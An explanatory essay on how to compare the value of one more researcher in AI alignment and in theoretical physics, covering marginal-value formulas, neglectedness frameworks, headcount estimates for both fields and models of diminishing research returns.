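# Comparing the value of one more researcher across scientific fields

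## The argument and the decisions it is used for

Comparing the value of one more researcher across scientific fields means estimating how much good an extra person would do in one field instead of another. Careers advisers make such estimates for students, and grant-makers make them when choosing causes. Governments face the same question when they divide a research budget. The method uses the economic concept of a margin. Much of its recent development comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or labour.

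People have compared AI with theoretical physics in these arguments since at least 2009. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Theoretical physics looks for the mathematical laws that govern matter, space and time. String theory, one of its branches, is a candidate for a "theory of everything" that would include gravity. The physicist Sean Carroll wrote in *The String Theory Backlash* (2006) that a result by Michael Green and John Schwarz led theorists everywhere to learn string theory. He added that it still dominated theoretical high-energy physics more than twenty years later, although particle accelerators had produced no surprising new results in that time.

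### Everyone, or one more person

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about machines overtaking human intelligence, the technology investor Peter Thiel reportedly said he wished everyone working on string theory would switch to AI or ageing. The source is a comment on Less Wrong, a discussion site about reasoning, according to which nobody present disagreed. The remark's exact wording is uncertain, because the account of Thiel's panel in The New Atlantis, a magazine on technology and society, does not include it.

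The remark came up again in 2011, in a thread for newcomers called *Welcome to Less Wrong! (2010-2011)*. A seventeen-year-old with the username Celestia had written about planning to study physics or economics. Wei Dai, a regular contributor, replied that the consensus on the site was that more very able people go into physics than would be best for society. Another contributor, komponisto, then brought up Thiel. Wei Dai conceded that it might be hard to argue that all string theorists should move, but said it was much easier to argue that "at the margins" fewer capable people should work on theoretical research and more on AI, ageing or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential).

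These are two different claims, and the second can be true while the first is false. Take two imaginary fields and measure the good they do each year in arbitrary units:

| | Researchers | Total good per year | Good per researcher | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large field | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Small field | 10 | 60 | 6 | 4 |

The average value of a field is the total good it does divided by its number of researchers, which is 10 units in the large field and 6 in the small one. The marginal value is the extra good one more researcher would add at the field's current size, which is 2 units in the large field and 4 in the small one. Marginal value is usually lower than average value because of diminishing returns. The first researchers take up the most promising questions, and each newcomer adds less than the one before. Someone who chose by average value would join the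 large field and do half as much good there as in the small one.

If Thiel's wish were applied to the same table, all 100 researchers would leave the large field and its 1,000 units would be lost. The small field would gain at most 4 units from each arrival, or 400 in all, so the total would fall by at least 600 units. Moving only one researcher would raise the total, because the large field would lose a little over 2 units and the small field would gain 4.

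The 4 units are an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Research seldom produces value evenly, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a result worth 400 units, with nothing otherwise, also has an expected value of 4. The figure also assumes that the newcomer's place would otherwise have stayed empty. If another candidate would have taken the post and done three-quarters of the same work, the newcomer adds only 1 of the 4 units. The large field may then be the better choice, provided that joining it would add a researcher rather than displace another candidate.

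The comment that recorded Thiel's remark also included the objection that nobody could think usefully about AI today without the work of people such as Newton and Darwin, and that string theory may turn out to matter in some equally unforeseen way. This is a strong argument against emptying a field but a much weaker one against moving one person, because physics would keep nearly all of its researchers and its chances of an unexpected discovery, and work on AI may have unforeseen uses too.

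Reasoning of this kind does not always favour the newer field. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that a few people might devote their lives to the Singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. But because able people were already doing so, he argued, everyone else had less need to. Each person who enters a field does lower the value of the next, but the argument does not show by how much, and a second AI researcher can be worth less than the first and still be worth more than one more physicist. His conclusion depends more on his other reason, which was that, given how little anyone then knew, there was relatively little worth saying on the subject. That amounts to a low estimate of what extra effort could achieve. Both his argument and Wei Dai's concern the value of one more researcher at a particular date, and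 applying either to a later year requires a new count of who works on what.

Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing who sat on the panel with Thiel, gave a plainer version. According to The New Atlantis, de Grey wanted as a boy to be a great pianist, then reflected that the world already had plenty of them. He later found that nobody was looking at how to stop ageing, and took that up.

### Three decisions

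The comparison serves three kinds of decision, and the same numbers can support different answers in each.

A student choosing a field commits one person's research-years, or years of full-time research. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, tells readers to look for the areas where an extra year of work will have the greatest impact, and calls this the single biggest thing they can do to increase their impact. One person barely changes the size of either field, so the student can treat both sizes as fixed. Students differ in ability and in who would otherwise have filled their place. Choosing a degree is also less binding than choosing a research field. In the Less Wrong thread, komponisto pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson had started in physics, and Vaniver defended a physics degree as a credible signal of ability that also teaches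 some problem-solving. Wei Dai's claim about the margin applies to the choice of career, and only indirectly to the choice of degree.

A funder buys research-years with its grants, so it has to consider their price. If a research-year costs twice as much in one field as in another, it must do twice as much good there to justify the same grant. The funder also needs to know whether someone else would have paid for the same work. Some funders look beyond single fields. In *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, Davidson (2022) examined for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) whether speeding up productivity growth should be a major philanthropic priority. An answer would give funders a benchmark for individual fields.

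When a government moves many posts between fields, each move changes the value of the next. In the table above, the first researcher to move adds 4 units to the small field, but the fiftieth adds less, and the large field loses more with each departure. A ministry therefore needs to estimate the whole returns curve, which relates the total research effort in a field to its progress, while a student needs only the slope at one point. Ministries also have to justify their choices in public, and the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed criteria for doing so in the 1960s.

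### Four factors

The considerations so far fit into one product:

marginal value = *s* × *V* × *q* × *c*

The result is the expected good that one year of research by a particular person adds to a field. Each factor depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook once the factor is written as a number.

The factor *s* is the number of doublings of the field's total effort that one research-year adds. If a field has already received *E* research-years, one more adds log₂(1 + 1/*E*) doublings, which is close to 1.44/*E* unless *E* is very small. For a field with 1,000 research-years, *s* is about 0.00144; for one with 100,000, it is about 0.0000144. Counting in doublings assumes logarithmic returns, under which each doubling adds the same amount of progress. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that this should often hold approximately for the expected benefits of work on a problem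 of unknown difficulty. The factor also depends on how the analyst defines the field. Someone who counts every machine-learning engineer as an alignment researcher will get a far smaller *s* than someone who counts only the people who publish on alignment.

*V*, the value of one doubling, is the good that would follow if the field's total effort doubled. Someone would make most discoveries eventually, so much of this value lies in having them earlier, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has stressed. Comparing *V* across fields assumes that a cure, a safer machine and a deeper theory of gravity can be valued on one scale. Such valuation is hard even within physics. In *Rating research risk*, Loeb notes that physicists measure the value of a theory by its agreement with experimental data, and asks how they should value one that nobody can yet test, such as string theory. A second assumption is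 that more effort would achieve something. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, remarked that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the prizes that success would bring, because nobody had a way to attack them. *V* is close to zero for such problems, however valuable a solution would be.

*q* is the person's productivity relative to a typical researcher in the field, who has a *q* of 1. A person's *q* can differ between fields, so using a figure from one field in another can mislead. A physicist with a *q* of 3 in physics may have a *q* of 0.5 in alignment research, at least for the first few years. On the 2009 panel, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view, telling the audience that what matters is what you need to do, not what you are good at or want to do. In the formula, this means choosing by *s* and *V* alone. That is reasonable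 when *s* × *V* differs between two fields by a factor of a thousand and *q* by a factor of three, but *q* can reverse the ranking when the gap in *s* × *V* is smaller.

*c* is the share of a researcher's work that nobody else would have done. It ranges from 0, if a replacement would have produced all of the work, to 1, if none of it would have been done without this researcher. It is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the researcher had stayed away. The usual simplification is to count only the work done in the post itself. A full account would also add any good work that the candidate who lost the place goes on to do elsewhere.

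Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them is a tenfold error in the answer. A choice between two fields depends only on ratios, so the unit of *V* cancels out. Suppose that a small field has 1,000 research-years behind it and a large one has 100,000, that a person's *q* would be 0.5 in the small field and 2 in the large one, and that *c* is the same in both. The small field gains a factor of 100 from *s* and loses a factor of 4 from *q*, so the person would do equal good in either field if a doubling of work in the large one were worth 25 times as much as a doubling in the small one. This is the break-even ratio. Judging whether a doubling in physics could be worth 25 times a doubling in alignment is often easier than putting a value on each.

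The formula holds only for small additions. If a ministry adds 1,000 research-years to a field that has accumulated 1,000, the total doubles exactly once. Multiplying the *s* of a single research-year by 1,000 gives 1.44 doublings, which is 44 per cent too high.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually make the comparison in other words. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* rates a problem by its scale, its neglectedness, its solvability (other writers say tractability) and the person's fit for the work. The first three began as loose headings, but they have definitions that multiply:

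- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra person

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving good done per extra person. For some time 80,000 Hours scored solvability by qualitative judgement. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, it then redefined solvability as the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve, perhaps 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy and 1 per cent where it is slow.

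With that definition, the two schemes match closely. *V* is scale times solvability, so if a complete solution is worth a million units and doubling resources solves 1 per cent of the problem, *V* is 10,000. Neglectedness corresponds to *s*, and personal fit to *q*. Keeping solvability separate from scale stops an analyst from crediting a field with the whole value of a problem when more work would solve only a small part of it.

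Neither scheme works for an empty field. The first person to enter it increases its resources by an infinite proportion, so their work is assigned infinite value even though it may produce nothing. De Grey found that nobody was looking at ageing, which was a good reason to look there, but if that were literally true, *s* would be undefined. The remedy is to count the related work that a newcomer would draw on as part of the field's resources. For ageing, this includes a good deal of ordinary biology.

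The factor *c* has no separate counterpart in the framework, and people tend to fold it into neglectedness. They say that a crowded field offers little because somebody else would have had the same idea anyway. This claim about replacement differs from the claim that the best questions in a crowded field have already been taken. Both may be true of the same field. But an analyst who marks a field down for crowding in *s*, and then sets a low *c* merely because the field is crowded, counts the same fact twice.

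## Counting the researchers already in each field

The factor *s* depends on *E*, the number of research-years a field has already received. An analyst who puts *E* at 1,000 when the true figure is 10,000 overestimates the value of one more researcher by a factor of ten. Such errors are easy to make because people disagree about where a field ends. Errors in the same direction in both fields distort the comparison less, so using the same rule to draw both boundaries matters more than counting either field exactly.

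### People employed to work on AI safety

Most counts cover AI safety, which includes misuse, security and policy as well as alignment. The most detailed headcount is from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organisations on the web and with an AI research tool, read their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then guessed how many full-time equivalents each had (two half-time people count as one). The totals were 620 at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022, the same person estimated 300 and 100 respectively.

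Some of that rise is real growth, and some comes from a longer list of organisations. The new data also raised the technical figure for 2016 from under 50 to over 100, partly because the method counts each organisation's present staff as if they had all been there since the year it was founded.

People in the field found that some estimates were too low and others too high. The estimate for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was 10, but one of its own researchers put the figure at about 18. The estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was 25, though perhaps only a quarter of its work concerned the risks in question. One organisation appeared twice. The larger omissions were Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety without calling it that. One commenter suggested that the total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low, because past revisions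 had raised it.

Counts at the big companies also suggest that the 2025 list is too low. It gave OpenAI 15 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column published in Mint, reports a 2026 count by the London firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. The firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who look for bugs in return for a bounty, so many of the 373 are not alignment researchers. But if only half of them are, that is still twice the 85 on the 2025 list, and all three companies on that list called the new figures too low, without offering their own. Allowing for growth of about a fifth a year, 1,000 technical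 researchers in dedicated posts is a reasonable, perhaps cautious, estimate for late 2026.

### Researchers outside the dedicated organisations

Much safety research is done by people whom any list of organisations would miss. A tracker launched in 2026 uses a language model to identify safety papers, by title and abstract, among all those accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3 per cent of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 per cent), though the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text could be retrieved, only 150 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list.

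Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found much the same growth in a separate classification of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with safety's share rising from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The agreement is reassuring, but both projects used language models to judge papers by title and abstract, so they may share some mistakes. Dedicated organisations may also do more than a sixth of the work, because they publish much of it as reports and blog posts, which conference records miss, and because the tracker looked for affiliations only on the first page and in part of the acknowledgements.

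The count also depends on what is labelled safety research. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training and methods for supervising capable systems make up 55 per cent of the tracker's safety papers. Much of the rest concerns attacks on models and defences against them. Counting only alignment work could nearly halve the total.

Estimating the number of researchers from papers also requires deciding how to count authors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identified 9,634 authors at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 whose relevant papers were all on safety rather than AI ethics. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more such papers, so counting every author as a full-time researcher would overstate the field's size several times over.

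A rough conversion from papers to full-time equivalents is still possible. Their data contain 3.2 authors per paper. The three conferences should accept about 1,750 safety papers in 2026 if NeurIPS keeps its usual share, which implies about 5,600 authors. If each spent a third of the year on the work, they would amount to nearly 1,900 full-time equivalents, around 1,600 of them outside the dedicated organisations. Including other conferences would raise the number outside those organisations to perhaps 2,000 and the total for the field to perhaps 3,000.

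A still wider count includes academics whose work helps with AI alignment, whatever its purpose. The 2020 essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimated their contribution, starting from 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI. Some of their work is research on the safety of present systems, and some is ordinary research that makes systems more capable and, as a by-product, more reliable. Suppose that 5 per cent of the work is of the first kind and 95 per cent of the second, that a tenth of the second also helps with present-day safety, and that a tenth of all this safety work carries over to far more advanced systems. Then 1.45 per cent of the total counts, which for 90,000 academics is about 1,300 people. The essay discounts such work by 80 per cent relative to work aimed directly at alignment, which leaves 260. For comparison, a review of the field's 2019 output,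 which the essay cites, covered about 110 researchers.

Critics thought the discount far too small. One replied that dedicated researchers did about 70 per cent of the work by value, because the core problems need people who are trying to solve them. On the figures above, that would put the discount at about 96 per cent. Another pointed out that this method makes almost any field look crowded. Universities employ many people who study animals, for example, but that doesn't make farm animal welfare well staffed. This second objection is decisive for a comparison between fields. If the count for alignment includes neighbouring computer science, the count for physics must include neighbouring mathematics, and both counts become too broad to describe the fields being compared. The better rule is to count people whose own work addresses the field's questions.

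### Theoretical physicists

Physics is older and better documented, but the data seldom separate theorists from experimenters. *Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019) reconstructed the careers of 135,877 physicists who published at least five classifiable papers between 1985 and 2015. It assigned 62,000 to condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, and 33,000 to high-energy physics, which studies elementary particles. These totals cover physicists active at any time in the three decades, rather than the number working at once, and 63 per cent of the physicists belong to more than one subfield. Because only 23 of Stephen Hawking's 124 papers were classified as high-energy physics, the method assigned him to general physics and astrophysics instead.

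INSPIRE, the literature database for fundamental physics, has the same problem. *Bibliometrics for collaboration works* (2019) counted 75,000 identified authors in it since about 1970, while *Biblioranking fundamental physics* (Strumia and Torre, 2018) gave a round figure of 100,000. Both totals include experimenters, whose papers can have up to 3,000 authors, while theory papers usually have two or three. To isolate theory, *Bibliometrics for collaboration works* used five subject categories from the preprint server arXiv: high-energy theory, phenomenology (which connects theories to experiments), lattice calculations, nuclear theory and gravitation. arXiv has no separate category for string theory.

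The number of string theorists depends on whether one counts them by their tools or by their topic. According to the physics blog post *Most of String Theory Is Not String Pheno* (2016), many string theorists spend their time on quantum field theories, the framework that all particle physicists use.

The best starting point is *Competition and survival in modern academia* (Sidelmann and Grimstrup, 2025), which traced the careers of people who published on a given topic within about three years of their first paper, excluding anyone whose publishing career lasted a single year. It counted 6,224 entrants to string theory and quantum gravity between 1985 and 2020, and 8,570 to quantum field theory and supersymmetry between 1975 and 2010. Nearly everyone who started before the 1980s was still publishing a decade later, but by the 2010s that share had fallen to half or less.

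Multiplying the number of people who enter a field each year by the average length of a career there gives an estimate of its workforce. About 173 people a year entered string theory and quantum gravity. If a constant fraction leaves each year and half have left after ten years, the average career lasts 14.4 years and the field settles at about 2,500 people. The sample omits physicists who switched into the subject later, which lowers the estimate, but it counts people who have moved to other topics as still active, which raises it.

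About a fifth to a quarter of the field-theory entrants also appear in the string theory sample. If we count them only once, the two groups together have about 360 entrants a year and 5,200 working researchers. This still leaves out many phenomenologists and lattice theorists, so 7,000 is a fair guess for high-energy theory. The census gives a similar figure. If half of its 33,000 high-energy physicists were theorists and two in five of those were working at any one time, there would have been 6,600. The evidence for theoretical physics as a whole is much weaker. If a quarter of all the physicists in the census were theorists and the same share of them were working, there would have been nearly 14,000, or perhaps 20,000 today, allowing for growth and junior researchers.

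### People at work and research-years to date

These figures count people, but the formula uses research-years. Fields with similar workforces can have accumulated very different amounts of research, depending on their age. A field that has grown by 21 per cent a year, as the technical organisations did on the 2025 data, has accumulated only about five times its current yearly effort. Safety research outside those organisations is more recent still, and its total output since 2019 is less than twice its current yearly output. String theory has had a large workforce for decades, and running the entry and exit rates forward from 1985 gives about 70,000 research-years by 2026.

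| Field and boundary | People at work, late 2026 | Research-years to date |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment, technical staff in dedicated posts | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| AI alignment, including outside researchers | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| String theory and quantum gravity | 2,500 | 70,000 |
| High-energy theory | 7,000 | 230,000 |
| All theoretical physics | 20,000 | 700,000 |

Any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of two, and those in the last row by more. The alignment rows still include some safety work that is not strictly alignment. Theorists at universities also teach, and counting only half their time would halve the physics entries in the last column.

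String theory has two and a half times as many people as the dedicated alignment organisations, but fourteen times as many accumulated research-years. An analyst who put current headcounts into the formula would therefore understate the gap between the fields by a factor of more than five. How the fields are defined makes an even larger difference. The ratio of research-years is about 8 for string theory compared with alignment in the broad sense, and 140 for all of theoretical physics compared with the dedicated organisations. Either comparison can be made honestly, but someone deciding between a doctorate in string theory and one in alignment should use a figure near the lower end, because condensed-matter theorists are not working on the questions that person would study.

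### Quality-adjusted research years

Research-years treat a first-year doctoral student and a leading professor alike. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, proposed a finer unit for judging its training programmes, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work that scores 1 on each of these weights:

| Weight | What scores 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
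| Labour | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks | half-time work, 0.5 |
| Type of researcher | a research scientist | professor, 10; engineer or doctoral student, 0.1 |
| Ability | the machine-learning average | an exceptionally productive scientist, 10 |
| Relevance | adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | finding trojans (hidden triggers in a model), 10; topics of little use to safety, 0 |
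| Productivity | the peak of a career | midway through a doctorate, about 0.5 |
| Timing | work done now | work done a year from now, 0.8 |
| Staying | certain to remain in AI | the probability of remaining |

A person's total is the product of their weights at each moment, summed over their career. For example, a grant might move a scientist of ability 10 from an irrelevant topic to research on trojans for one year. The weights are 1 for type, 10 for ability and 10 for relevance, which multiply to 100. The discount for timing averages about 0.9 over the year, which reduces this to 90, and smaller adjustments reduce it to the Center's own figure of 84. A doctoral student of the same ability, funded for five years, yields only 8.7.

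The count depends heavily on the weights. A group of one professor, three scientists and six doctoral students, all average and all working on the reference topic, counts as 13.6 scientists before the other adjustments, with the professor counting as 10. If a professor's weight were 3 instead, the total would be 6.6. The Center described most of its values as first-pass guesses, drawn from its staff and from surveys of practitioners, and acknowledged that plausible disagreements about relevance alone could change a result by a factor of a thousand.

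QARYs also leave out everything except technical research. They exclude the 500 people in governance and advocacy, as well as the politicians and lobbyists whose decisions may determine whether anyone applies the research. Money for computing appears only as a cost.

QARYs can't be used for physics as currently defined. Their relevance weight values hours on each topic by how much they contribute to AI safety, so nearly all of string theory would score 0, and the comparison would be settled by definition. A physicist could define a similar unit around a reference topic in physics, but the exchange rate between the two units would have to come from *V*. Measuring a field in QARYs also requires measuring the newcomer in them. Raising *V* or *q* for relevance or ability that the weights already include would then count it twice.

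## How much one more researcher adds: models of diminishing returns

The factor *s* is based on logarithmic returns, so one more researcher counts for a hundred times as much in a field with 1,000 past research-years as in an equally valuable field with 100,000. Under other plausible returns curves the difference is tenfold or threefold, so the choice of curve matters as much as the count of research-years.

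### One problem of unknown difficulty

In a 2014 series of essays, Cotton-Barratt began with problems whose difficulty nobody could estimate even to the nearest power of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but its cost can be roughly estimated. For simplicity, he assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, the total amount of work needed to solve it, and that any less work achieves nothing.

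Since nobody knows *D* beforehand, the analyst has to spread probability over its possible values. Cotton-Barratt suggested that someone who is really ignorant of *D* should give no tenfold range, from *X* to 10*X*, more than a 30 per cent chance of containing it. He approximated such widely spread beliefs with a uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale, so that *D* is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 research-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. The approximation is crude, but in his example it stays within about a factor of two of the smooth curve over the central range.

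If the box runs from *D*₁ to *D*₂, the chance that a total effort of *E* solves the problem is the fraction of the box that *E* has covered:

chance of success = ln(*E*/*D*₁) ÷ ln(*D*₂/*D*₁)

The slope of this curve gives the extra chance from one more research-year:

gain = 1 ÷ (*E* × ln(*D*₂/*D*₁))

Suppose the box runs from 100 to 1,000,000 research-years. The upper limit is 10,000 times the lower, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21. After 1,000 research-years, the chance that the problem has been solved is 25 per cent, and one more research-year adds about 1 in 9,200. After 100,000, the chance is 75 per cent, and one more adds about 1 in 920,000. Each doubling in between adds 7.5 percentage points. In a wider box, each doubling would add less, but one more research-year would still add 100 times as much after 1,000 research-years as after 100,000.

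These are the chances before anyone starts. If 1,000 research-years have gone by without success, *D* must be higher than that, so the analyst discards the part of the box below 1,000 and rescales the rest. This replaces *D*₂/*D*₁ in the formula with *D*₂/*E*. One more research-year now adds a chance of 1 in 6,900 after 1,000 research-years and 1 in 230,000 after 100,000, so the ratio falls from 100 to 33. It falls because the older problem's solution must lie within the one power of ten that remains. This result depends on the ceiling of a million, which is a guess. Cotton-Barratt also considered the Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling. One more unit of effort then adds α/*E*, where α is a constant that has to be estimated from other problems, and the ratio is 100 again.

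Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. For problems that might be impossible, a reply to a reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the essay that sets out this model, suggested multiplying the result by the probability *p* that a solution exists. Years of failure should also lower *p*. If *p* starts at 50 per cent in the example above, it falls to 43 per cent after 1,000 research-years without a solution and to 20 per cent after 100,000, which raises the ratio from 33 to 71.

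Cotton-Barratt described two cases in which the model fails. In the first, a problem combines a step of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable labour, so it can't be solved with less than 1,000 units in total. In the second, people already know a slow method that takes 100,000 units and are looking for a quicker one. Returns are then roughly logarithmic until the total reaches 100,000 units, when success is certain. In both cases the analyst knows something definite about *D* and should use it.

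### A field of many problems

A field usually works on many problems at once. For this case Cotton-Barratt assumed that difficulties range over several powers of ten, that harder problems are not much more or less valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. In his worked example there are 100 problems of equal benefit. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort and each of the others takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hundredth takes 125. All of them together take 2,610 units. (He gave 2,484, which leaves out the last problem.)

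If researchers solve the easiest problems first, solving *n* of them takes 20 × (1.05ⁿ − 1) units of effort. An effort of *E* therefore solves about 20.5 × ln(1 + *E*/20) problems, which is close to a plain logarithm once *E* is well above 20. This is because difficulty doubles about every 14 problems, so each batch of 14 takes about twice as much effort as the last for the same benefit.

| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Solved, all in parallel |
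|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |

In the last column, researchers cannot tell easy problems from hard ones and divide their effort equally among all those still unsolved. They do worse throughout, but their returns diminish more slowly. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems instead of 100, it falls by a factor of 1.9. The decline is slower than logarithmic because effort concentrates on fewer and fewer remaining problems. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this happens often, since most fields find more questions as they grow. Real researchers know something about difficulty, so they fall somewhere between the two columns.

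The approximation is worst at the beginning and end of a field. Raising total effort from 5 units to 10 doubles the number of problems solved from 4 to 8, so returns do not yet diminish, and after 2,610 units every problem is solved. Cotton-Barratt reports that Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. The first grew as the logarithm of the second in mature fields, but as its square root in new ones. It is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress. If the square-root pattern holds for progress in a young field such as alignment, each doubling adds 1.41 times as much as the previous one, and an analyst who estimates *V* from past doublings will underestimate it.

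### How far tractability can vary

Some effective altruists argue that, if returns are logarithmic, most problems that anyone seriously considers should differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem gives a 10 per cent chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort, to reach the same chance. With that much effort, humanity could probably do better than 10 per cent on most things that are possible at all, including a settlement on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be solved by a single doubling, and few such problems remain. Most problems should therefore lie between 1 and 100 per cent per doubling. Someone might justify giving a good share of resources to one problem, when another is 300 times as large, by saying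 that the larger is 100 times less tractable. If the argument is right, that is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion by algebra. The gain from one more unit of effort is written as *k*/*E*. In the box model, *k* equals *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*E*), where *p* is now the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *y*. A pessimist who sees an even chance of success before effort has grown a thousandfold gets a *k* of 0.072. An optimist who sees a two-thirds chance within a hundredfold increase gets 0.145. Although they disagree a good deal about the problem, their estimates of *k* differ only by a factor of two, because the logarithm shrinks the difference in *y*/*E*.

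The hundredfold argument includes a list of exceptions. Some tasks have no diminishing returns, like clearing a heap of rubbish, where each hour removes about as much as the last. Others follow a different curve. When Covid-19 appeared, raising spending from one million dollars to two million could not have vaccinated the world, but raising it from 100 billion to 200 billion might have. A solution may also be physically impossible, or nobody may have a plan of attack, which was Hamming's reason for not working on antigravity.

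Critics have added that the answer depends on how broadly one defines a problem. Suppose alignment takes twenty years to solve. Today, working on "alignment" is the same activity as working on "the part of alignment that will be finished by tomorrow", but doubling the effort would complete very different shares of the two. The argument therefore works only for problems of roughly comparable size. It is also least reliable for the most neglected problems, since an obstacle such as a legal ban on foreign funding may be keeping people away.

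Even if the argument is right, comparisons between two fields still need to account for tractability. Physics has between 8 and 140 times as much accumulated research as alignment, and a hundredfold difference in tractability could offset most or all of that gap.

### The growth economists' version

Economists who study long-run growth use an equation for the yearly output of research:

new ideas per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

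*L* is the number of researchers at work, *A* is the stock of ideas they can build on, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas in a year; if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is positive, earlier results help more than they hinder, as new instruments and theorems often do. When it is negative, the depletion of easier ideas outweighs that help. The economist Charles Jones uses this equation in several papers. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), he reports that the American economy's record roughly fits a φ of −2 if λ is 1.

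In this equation, average output per researcher is the total divided by *L*, or δ × *L*^(λ−1) × *A*^φ. The slope of the total with respect to *L* is λ times that amount, so one more researcher adds λ times the average, or three-quarters of it when λ is 0.75. If δ × *A*^φ is 1, a field of 1,000 people has 178 ideas a year, or 0.178 each, and the next person adds 0.133. A field of 100,000 has 5,623 ideas a year, or 0.056 each, and the next person adds 0.042.

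The figure of 0.75 is only an illustration. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used 1 as their benchmark and 0.75 as a check, and noted that economists have no consensus on λ. They added that λ may be lower in the short run than in the long run, because a field that doubles within a year will duplicate more work than one that doubles over a generation. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and found an average of only about 0.2, which would mean that a newcomer adds a fifth as much as the average researcher. However, they also found signs of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour.

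Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, help explain the spread. When effort and output both grow at steady rates, an analyst can estimate only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, not the two parameters separately. Jones's pair of values gives a ratio of one-third, but so does a λ of 0.75 with a φ of −1.25. Erdil and his colleagues also found that in practice the model often fits the data no better than it would with λ set to 0, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. This seems to be due more to weak data than to researchers having no effect.

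Differences in ability also complicate the estimates. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially as the profession has expanded, and that this explains much of the apparent decline in research productivity. If so, research questions have become harder more slowly than the raw figures suggest. The formula for marginal value includes ability as a separate factor, *q*, so an analyst who takes λ or φ from headcounts not adjusted for ability and then gives a newcomer a low *q* may be counting lower ability twice.

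Treating λ as a constant is itself a simplification, as a small model in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) makes clear. A subject contains a fixed number of subproblems, and each scientist has the same chance *b* of solving any one of them in a year. With *u* scientists at work:

solved in a year = (1 − (1 − *b*)^*u*) × subproblems still open

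If *b* is 1 per cent and 100 subproblems are open, 10 scientists solve about 9.6 of them, and an eleventh would add 0.90. A hundred scientists solve 63, and one more adds 0.37. Three hundred solve 95, and one more adds 0.05. λ, the newcomer's contribution divided by the average scientist's, falls from 0.95 to 0.58 and then to 0.15. A λ measured in a field of thousands may therefore be far too low for a field of a few dozen, even if both study similar questions. The philosopher Philip Kitcher used curves of a similar shape for the chance that a research method succeeds. The second term accounts for depletion. After a hundred scientists have worked for a year, 37 subproblems remain, and the same hundred will solve only 23 the next year.

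### When one field is a hundred times larger

Each model gives a different answer when two fields are otherwise alike and one is a hundred times as large as the other.

| Model | Value of a newcomer to the small field, relative to the large one |
|---|---|
| No diminishing returns | 1 |
| Crowding only, λ = 0.75 | 3 |
| Square root of total effort | 10 |
| Depletion only, φ = −2, every idea worth the same | 22 |
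| Crowding only, λ = 0.2 | 40 |
| Logarithmic returns | 100 |

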